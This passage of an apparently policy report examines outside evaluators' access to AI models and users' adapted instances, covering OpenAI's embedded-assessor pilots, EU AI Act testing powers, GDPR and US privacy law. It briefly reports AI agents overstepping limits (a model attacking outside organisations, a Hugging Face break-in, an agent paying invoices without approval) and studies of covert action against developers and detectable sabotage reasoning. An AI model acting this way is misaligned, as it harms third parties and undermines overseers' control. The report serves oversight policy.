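Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will examine at least one such model. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full report. Transluce can approach the committee directly, and the committee hears disputes that Transluce cannot settle with its contact at OpenAI or with executives.

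Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a developer attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

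The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's mistake. It also lets a company keep an awkward fact unpublished by declining to confirm it, if the assessors can't prove it another way.

### Critics of the pilots

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other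 employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo has since become more critical. Alex Meinke, who leads its research, says OpenAI has narrowed the pilot to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo may be unable to say whether the models act covertly against their developers, since a clean result would cover only that part of training.

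Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. But he thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He doubts that Goodfire's role counts as outside assessment, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

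Two documents published in September offer a clearer standard than the phrase "employee-like". One, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators who have no other significant business with the developer, a mix of organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees doing the same kind of work. It says redactions should be limited in time and protect only a short list of interests, such as intellectual property and individual privacy.

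OpenAI's pilots do fairly well on the mix of organisations and on openness about terms, but they fail on access. Transluce's redaction clause covers any non-public information, which is broader than the Forum's list. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce announced these terms. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment for early 2027, though its details are not yet decided. At Anthropic, METR comes closer to the Forum's conditions, while Accenture, which helps companies deploy AI, may have more trouble with the rule about other business.

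The second document, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose lead author is also Charnock, sets out seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Pilots of six weeks or four months are much shorter, and a company could improve its behaviour while the assessors are there. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce does better on escalation, because it lets assessors go to people above the managers they are assessing.

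### The White House deadlines

More developers may work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

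The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards are due. OpenAI says its four pilots fulfill its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If a six-week visit with limited access is enough, the other companies have little to do to meet the deadline. Either way, the auditors' job is to examine how a company manages its own risks, all of which they could do without opening any customer's instance.

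### Do any of these arrangements cover customers' instances?

None of the published terms gives outside evaluators access to a system that has adapted to its users. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire is studying training. Apollo's four questions concern training, evaluations, internal use and whether reasoning about sabotage would be detectable. Testing before release happens too early to include any customer's instance.

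GovAI's recommendations have the same focus. It wants every assessment to cover the monitoring of a developer's internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. This suits the dangers that worry GovAI most, because an agent inside an AI company can reach the weights and the training code, while the insurer's fine-tuned model in Case B cannot.

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories go further and explicitly exempt sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties from their access condition. They also accept redactions that protect this data. Anthropic likewise lists customer data among the categories it can redact. An evaluator with employee-level access could therefore still have no right to open a user's memory store, and many employees presumably have no such right either.

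Some existing work comes close to testing adapted instances. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might, to estimate the worst they could do. Outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. The assessors did not run the training themselves, because OpenAI thought few organisations outside the big developers had the infrastructure. The exercise could help set a safety margin by showing what an adapted model might become, but it used no real customer's data.

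The agents that OpenAI's own staff use are probably the closest thing to a real adapted instance that an assessor can reach. If a researcher there has worked with an agent for months, it may have saved notes, project files and standing instructions much like those of a customer's dot. Apollo's question about internal use could lead its team to examine such agents. Because OpenAI is both the developer and the customer here, no second party has to consent. However, an agent that writes training code for AI researchers is weak evidence of how one that handles a family's mail would behave.

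OpenAI could in principle connect an assessor working in its offices to the customers' instances it hosts, as in Cases A and B, if its promises to customers and the law allow it. The assessor would not find the bank's memory store in Case C or the home user's files in Case D at OpenAI.

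## Can a regulator compel access to a user's adapted instance?

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the embedded assessments on their premises, and could have refused them. The European Commission does not need a developer's agreement: since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to an AI model and fine a developer that refuses. But the AI Act gives the Commission this power over "general-purpose AI models", and a dot with a year of its owner's memories is more than a model. Whether the power covers the rest depends on a few phrases that have rarely been applied so far.

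### How the EU power works

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

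The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally starts by asking for documents. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, it can request the technical documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and mention the possible fines for wrong or misleading answers. The Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

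Article 92 covers evaluations of the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can either test a model to check the provider's compliance if the documents were not enough, or test one of the most powerful models to investigate "systemic risks". In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Office can use the systemic ground without suspecting that the provider has broken a rule. The typical trigger is an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, which can issue one by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

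Systemic risk is defined narrowly, though. Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, it must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A single adapted instance that sends false invoices would not qualify, but a memory system that made millions of agents less likely to refuse harmful requests might. A drop in refusals like the one Shao and colleagues measured in their coding agent would be a reason to investigate.

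A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

### What the Commission can ask to see

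Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface that programs use to send requests to a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, gives the details. Its Article 2 lists model weights, source code, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model".

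Access under the regulation "may include but is not limited to" every level that the provider's employees have, so it can exceed theirs. This goes further than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September, and much further than the terms OpenAI gave Transluce. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation.

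The Commission's decision can help testers of adapted instances by setting minimum speed and throughput, since a propensity test can need thousands of runs. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the testers do, so that the provider cannot learn the test questions. This could cause trouble with private instances, because the owner of a memory store may want a record of who opened it. The regulation limits the switch-off to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, but it does not mention a substitute log.

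The regulator's access is also limited. It has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the decision has to state the components, conditions and time limit. A request for every user's memories, with no explanation of why a sample wouldn't do, would probably fail this test.

### Who would do the testing?

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation for it. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by procurement, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel. The experts must sign a declaration of interest, keep business secrets confidential and have adequate security. The provider can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but it can't veto the appointment.

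Article 3 of the regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have such agreements from 2026. The agreements do not automatically exclude these groups, but the people who know most about the inside of OpenAI and Anthropic are the ones whose independence is easiest to question.

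The Commission also has few people of its own for this work. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

### Is a user's memory part of the model?

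Regulation 2026/1755 depends entirely on Article 92, which gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A Commission regulation that fills in the details of a law cannot widen that law. This power therefore covers a memory store only if the store counts as part of the model, or if testers cannot properly evaluate the model without it.

Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, a model becomes an AI system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Saved memories, connected mailboxes and retrieval software look like such components, which suggests that they are not part of the model. On that reading, GPT-6 Astra is the model and a dot is a system built on it.

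The best counterargument rests on the phrase "system state", which the regulation does not define. It could mean only the temporary contents of a running model, such as its input text, its hidden reasoning and the values passing between its layers. The words "during interaction with the model" fit this reading, since they suggest a session that the testers started. The phrase could also include whatever the product loads into the session, which for a dot means its memories.

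Even the narrow reading is useful. An evaluator who can modify the state can write an invented memory store into it and see how the model's behaviour changes, using OpenAI's real memory-selection software if the order covers that too. The evaluator could also insert a real user's memories if the user had handed them over, but the narrow reading gives no right to take them from OpenAI's storage.

The reference to hosting infrastructure raises a similar problem. The computers that host GPT-6 Astra may also hold customers' adapters and files, so an inspector could have technical access to them. But the purpose of the inspector's access is to evaluate the model, and being able to reach customers' adapters and files does not create a legal reason to open them.

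Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask for more access than a developer's own employees have. OpenAI might therefore have to create a special means of access for evaluators, even if none of its employees can read users' memories in the ordinary course of work. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have to weaken its encryption. The ban on constraints that impede an evaluation could support such a demand, but the requirement that access be appropriate could defeat it. If the customer holds the only key, no order to the developer will produce readable data. Even where the developer holds the key, data protection law may block some requests, and the AI Act leaves that law in force.

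### Whose model is a fine-tuned model?

A fine-tuned model is easier to describe as a "model" than a memory store is, but it is difficult to decide whose model it is. This matters because the Commission can send an Article 92 request only to a provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act itself does not settle who is responsible after a customer modifies a model. The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines.

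Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Hardly any customer will get near that threshold. Suppose the insurer in Case B trains three times on 100,000 claims letters of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 150 million tokens. Training takes very roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters would need about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁴. The insurer would have to train on about 18,000 times as much text to cross the threshold.

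The threshold in the guidelines is deliberately high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. This spares thousands of ordinary businesses from duties meant for developers such as OpenAI. However, computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The same blog reports that institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities with fairly small datasets, and in the emergent misalignment experiments a narrow set of coding examples changed how models behaved.

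The rule may be flexible enough to cover the worrying cases. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats the one-third figure as a rule of thumb and "significant change" as the real test. If so, the Commission could argue that a security company that fine-tunes a model on unpublished software flaws has become a provider, even though it used little computing power. That argument is harder to make because the Commission's FAQ ties the exception specifically to the one-third figure.

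If the insurer is not a provider, OpenAI may still be one for the fine-tuned version. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, explains that later development by or on behalf of the original provider, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, is part of the same model's lifecycle. In Case B, OpenAI trains the model on its own computers and stores the result, but the insurer chooses the data and wants the model for itself. A regulator could call this OpenAI's further development of its own model, and OpenAI could reply that the insurer modified the model with a rented tool. The guidelines' focus on "downstream" modifiers seems to favour OpenAI. On OpenAI's reading, the fine-tuned model would have no provider of its own, although OpenAI would still be answerable for the base model.

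### Powers over AI systems

The EU has separate powers over AI systems, and these may matter more for adapted instances. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that adapt after deployment, as an assistant with memory plainly does after a year of use.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reorganised these powers. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises providers whose systems run on their own models. ChatGPT and dots fit this description because OpenAI makes both the products and the models. Exceptions include certain systems in critical infrastructure and some that financial institutions provide.

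The AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It can inspect business premises in the EU and copy data on any medium, with a judge's authorisation if national law requires it. It can order a company to keep all the data needed to assess compliance, which could stop a dot's memory from being overwritten during an investigation. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

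These powers come closer to reaching an adapted instance than Article 92 does, but their purpose is narrower. The AI Office can use them only to supervise obligations under the Act, and most everyday assistants have few. Such assistants must not manipulate people in seriously harmful ways, for example, and must tell people that they are dealing with an AI. An inspector could therefore ask whether a dot's memories had made it manipulate its owner. It is less clear which obligation would cover a dot that pays invoices without waiting for approval.

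It is also unclear how much "their AI systems" includes. OpenAI could argue that giving the inspectors a new account is enough. The Office could answer that the system includes the memories OpenAI stores for its users, because that is how the product works in practice. The order need only be "in the exercise of its competences", so what it covers may depend on the suspected breach. For example, inspectors could hardly check a complaint about manipulation through memory using an account that has no memories.

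When one company builds a system on another company's model, national authorities generally take over. This would normally apply to the insurer's claims software in Case B and the bank's agent in Case C. For banks and insurers, the national financial supervisor usually has this role if the system is "high-risk", a legal category that covers uses such as credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance.

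For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the datasets used for training and testing. If the insurer fine-tuned a model to price health policies, the authority could ask for the letters used in training. It can get the source code only after other checks have failed. Under Article 75, an authority that can't get the information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to get it from the model's provider. The insurer would also have its own claim to technical access, because a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system has to agree in writing with the system's provider on what access it will give. But the omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and most claims-letter systems and bank agents would not be high-risk anyway.

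Private individuals are almost entirely outside these powers. An operator can be a provider or a "deployer", someone who uses a system under their own authority, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. So the authorities can't use the Act to order the home user in Case D to hand over a folder of memory files.

### What the Code of Practice adds after release

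The EU's Code of Practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, also covers access after release. Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions.

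This helps an evaluator build imitation instances, but it does not provide real ones. The "most capable version" is one the developer has put on the market, and a customer's fine-tuned model is usually not offered to anyone else. The Code expects signatories to monitor how people use their models and suggests privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but the developer does that analysis itself.

A signatory can also skip some of this access for a model it shows to be as safe as one already assessed. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information. In August the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor use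 after release.

The Code may become more specific about assessors who work inside companies. The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asks what access such evaluators should have. Its examples include internal models, training data, logs from internal use and incident records, but not customers' instances.

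### The first requests and the research exemption

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not find them simple. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

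OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the main test case. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open within the month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. On this account, neither company has yet been ordered to give access to a model.

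The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work before release. Lawyers have argued that these exclusions cover the two incidents, because both happened during testing. People who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

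The Commission has reasonable arguments. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that hacks a real company is certainly acting outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which the break-in was not. Andrš (2026) argues more broadly in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases.

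The dispute matters less for customers than for developers' own staff. The exemption does not protect a user's dot, which exists only because OpenAI has put its model on the market. But the Commission may have no power over an agent that has worked for months beside OpenAI's researchers on an unreleased model, though an embedded assessor may be able to examine it.

### The United States

No American law gives a government body a general power to test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies on voluntary agreements and cannot order a company to give it access to an instance. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but it did not give the government a right to run the tests itself. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

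The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers would have to take part before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Like Article 92, the bill is aimed at what the developer built, and it would not clearly cover memories that a user added later.

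California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose information but not to let outsiders test their systems. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, a report on their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

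New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law after amendments. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but does not set up state testing of models.

A regulator or prosecutor can still investigate one particular instance by ordinary means. A state attorney general can subpoena records, and in a lawsuit a court can order a company to produce logs, with limits to protect other people. These records could suit an incident investigation, where the evidence concerns a single instance. They would not give testers a working copy to run, unless a judge ordered something much more unusual than producing documents.

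### Britain and China

No dedicated AI law backs Britain's AI Security Institute, so a developer can refuse its tests. The government has discussed legislation for the most powerful models since 2024 but has not introduced a bill. Other British regulators have compulsory powers for their own purposes. The data protection regulator can inspect how a company handles personal data, and Ofcom can require online services to demonstrate how their systems work. Neither power was designed to test whether an agent has become dangerous.

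China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* are broader on paper. When the authorities inspect a service, its provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give the technical and data support they need. Because the duty applies to a service, inspectors do not have to decide whether a memory store is part of a model. They must keep personal information confidential. The measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so Cases B and C might fall outside the measures if only the company's own staff used the system.

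### The four cases under EU law

In the table, "text" marks an answer that follows fairly directly from the words of the law, and "interpretation" marks one that a court or the Commission could decide either way.

| Case | Base model | Adapted state |
|---|---|---|
| A: consumer assistant | Yes, from the developer under Article 92 (text) | Possibly, through an order for access to the developer's AI system (text for the power over the system; interpretation for whether it covers real users' memories) |
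| B: hosted fine-tuned model | Yes, from the developer (text) | Fine-tuned weights: possibly, if they count as a version of the developer's model (interpretation). Training letters: yes, from the insurer, but only for a high-risk system and once those rules apply (text) |
| C: ZDR agent with outside memory | Yes, from the developer (text) | Not from the developer, which does not hold it (text). From the bank through its supervisor, if the system is high-risk (interpretation for memories collected during use) |
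| D: agent on the user's computer | Yes, from the model's provider, if the model is on the EU market (text) | Not from a private user (text). From a memory service, only if it counts as an operator of an AI system (interpretation) |

In Case C, even if the Commission obtained GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and the financial supervisor obtained the memory store from the bank, a tester would still need to run the two together. The Act requires the authorities to cooperate, and an expert appointed by the Commission could in theory load the bank's memories into the model during an evaluation. But no provision expressly obliges OpenAI or the bank to rebuild the agent, and the supervisor would need a reason to pass the bank's customer records to someone studying the model.

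## What do privacy and trade-secret law allow a tester to see?

Privacy and trade-secret law limit how a tester may handle the contents of an adapted instance, even if the tester has an order from the Commission or an invitation from the developer. An assistant that helped its owner through a divorce holds facts about the owner, the former spouse, their children and probably a lawyer. European law requires a justification for each use of such facts. American law depends more on who wants the records and who holds them. The developer, the customer and the tester may also have trade secrets in the same instance.

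### Which parts of an instance are personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. That clearly includes a memory store. It generally includes a vector store built from someone's letters too, because information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

Fine-tuned weights are harder to classify. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, considered them at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters after training. A model trained on personal data is therefore anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if the risk is insignificant that someone could extract data about people in the training set or that queries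 could return such data, even by accident. Authorities decide case by case, taking into account every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

The insurer's model in Case B might not pass. It was trained several times on the same claims letters, and repetition makes a model more likely to recite text. If an evaluator runs it 3,000 times, any of those runs could reveal a claimant's name. Unless the insurer has good evidence to the contrary, a tester should treat the weights as personal data.

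A memory store can still fall under the GDPR after the names in it are replaced. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that data with the names replaced may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But a year of memories about one person will often identify them anyway, since few people share the same job, street, illness and divorce.

### Who is responsible for the test?

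Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In Case A, the developer is normally the controller. In Cases B and C, the insurer and the bank are normally the controllers, and the developer is their processor.

The simplest arrangement is for the insurer to hire a tester and set the terms, in which case the tester can be another processor. A tester who decides independently what to look for and what to keep becomes a controller, with a controller's full duties. OpenAI could not invite METR to examine the insurer's model for OpenAI's own purposes, because a processor has to follow its customer's instructions. In Cases B and C, therefore, the customer has to agree to the test or a law has to require it.

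A tester who becomes a controller may also have to check whether the model's developer obtained and used personal data lawfully. The EDPB expects this check from an organisation that deploys a model containing personal data. Its definition of deployment can include any operation after development, so it seems to cover a test.

### What justifies the test under the GDPR?

A controller needs one of the legal bases listed in the GDPR to process personal data, and the choice depends on who is testing. A public body would normally rely on a public task laid down in law. The Commission follows a separate regulation for EU institutions, with very similar rules. Article 92 of the AI Act provides a public task for testing a base model, but a public task cannot extend beyond the law that creates it. Because it is unclear whether a memory store is part of "the model", the legal basis for processing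 the personal data in it is also uncertain.

A private evaluator would need the owner's consent or a "legitimate interest". The EDPB describes three steps for relying on a legitimate interest:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Measuring how often memory leads an assistant to skip its owner's approval would probably qualify, while "AI safety" in general may be too vague.
2. There must be no less intrusive way to pursue it. An evaluator who could learn the same thing from an invented memory store has no right to use a real one. This favours a small calibration sample over access to everyone's instances.
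3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Their reasonable expectations matter here, and someone who confides in ChatGPT probably doesn't expect METR to run a copy of the assistant.

Protections can help with the third step only if they go beyond what the law already requires. For example, an evaluator might promise to keep only a score.

Purpose limitation also restricts testing. The owner supplied the memories to get help from an assistant, and testing is a new purpose. Unless the owner consents or a law provides for the test, the controller has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Relevant factors under the GDPR include the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the safeguards. A developer checking its own assistant has a fairly good argument for compatibility. Giving the data to an outsider is harder to justify, although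 the GDPR generally treats scientific research with proper safeguards as compatible. That might help a research group like METR more than an inspector checking compliance.

### Health data and people who never agreed

The GDPR forbids the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The EDPB's opinion does not analyse this rule in detail, but it cites a 2023 judgment against Meta that has serious consequences for testers. Under that judgment, when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies.

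A year of saved memories will almost certainly contain a sensitive fact. A test can also produce sensitive facts that nobody stored. Salha-Galvan and Xu call this inferential leakage and give the example of a shopping assistant that infers a major event in someone's life from searches and purchases. They want auditors to check for such inferences, so a thorough privacy audit has to expose the auditor to a lot of private information.

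The owner can lift the ban on processing their own sensitive data by giving explicit consent. Otherwise the tester needs an exception, such as substantial public interest or scientific research, and both of these need a basis in EU or national law. The AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but has no similar exception for testing whether an agent will spend its owner's money without asking.

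The owner cannot consent for anyone else. The memory store might record a former husband's drinking, a colleague's pregnancy or a friend's politics. For ordinary facts about these people, a tester can rely on a public task or a legitimate interest. The tester must normally inform them, unless this would take disproportionate effort. If the former husband's drinking counts as health data, the tester needs his explicit consent or a law that covers the test.

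I think this is the hardest part of the GDPR for a tester, because even a willing owner cannot solve it. A strict reading would also cause trouble for the assistant, since OpenAI stores the same facts without asking the husband. Regulators may therefore hesitate to apply it only to testers.

### Disclosure and searches in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. One exception allows disclosure with the consent of a party to the communication or, for a processing service, the subscriber.

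It is uncertain whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model. Congress wrote it for services such as email. OpenAI could argue that a message to ChatGPT is a message to OpenAI, so OpenAI can itself consent to disclosure. The Act's rules for processing services apply only if the provider is not authorized to use the contents for other purposes. OpenAI may use consumer chats to improve its models unless the user opts out, but it does not train on business customers' data by default. The insurer in Case B may therefore have more protection under the Act than the owner of a personal dot.

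Where the Act applies, it restricts government testers more than private ones. A provider may give a private evaluator records that reveal no contents, such as how often an account was active, but it generally can't volunteer them to a government body like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In practice, officials need a search warrant to force a provider to disclose contents. A warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and a routine safety test involves no suspected crime.

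The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable government searches also limits inspections of business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to obtain a neutral review before facing a penalty for refusing. An American AI inspector could therefore issue a subpoena that the developer can contest, but probably could not demand entry on the spot. The Court has allowed surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but AI is not yet one of them.

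The Fourth Amendment has given users little protection of their own for records that a company holds about them. But in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a phone's location history, as a federal appeals court had already done for email. An AI system's memory of its user seems closer to these records than to a hotel register. The Amendment does not restrict private evaluators unless they are acting for the government.

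The main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It does not protect what someone tells a general-purpose assistant about an illness. If the insurer in Case B sells health cover, its claims letters are protected. The insurer could share them by hiring an evaluator under a HIPAA contract, removing 18 kinds of identifier, or having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Some states go further, and Washington requires many companies outside HIPAA to get consent before sharing health data.

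### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case shows how much user data an American court can reach. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its backer Microsoft in 2023, and other publishers and authors have brought related claims. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's November 2025 objection, the company compresses old conversations before storing them and can then search them only by a few labels, such as the date. The newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million.

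OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out business and API customers, so it did not cover the arrangements in Cases B and C.

The two sides then disagreed about whether the newspapers should get the whole sample. The newspapers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their requests, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms. It argued that handing over the rest would expose millions of people who had used ChatGPT for things like intimate letters, immigration questions and personal finances. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing those details would fail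 to protect its users. She also pointed to a case in which Anthropic had produced 5 million records, but OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered them voluntarily.

Wang soon extended the order to the authors in the class action, and a December filing by OpenAI (2025) shows that she refused to pause it while OpenAI appealed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The law firm Jones Walker explains that he considered users' privacy interests sincere but found three safeguards adequate: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying information, and a court order restricting use of the evidence. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted"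 their messages to OpenAI.

Stein also accepted that conversations without any newspaper text could matter, since they might show whether ChatGPT competes with the newspapers. Similarly, a tester measuring how often assistants misbehave needs ordinary cases, because the tester cannot calculate a rate if the developer selects only suspicious ones.

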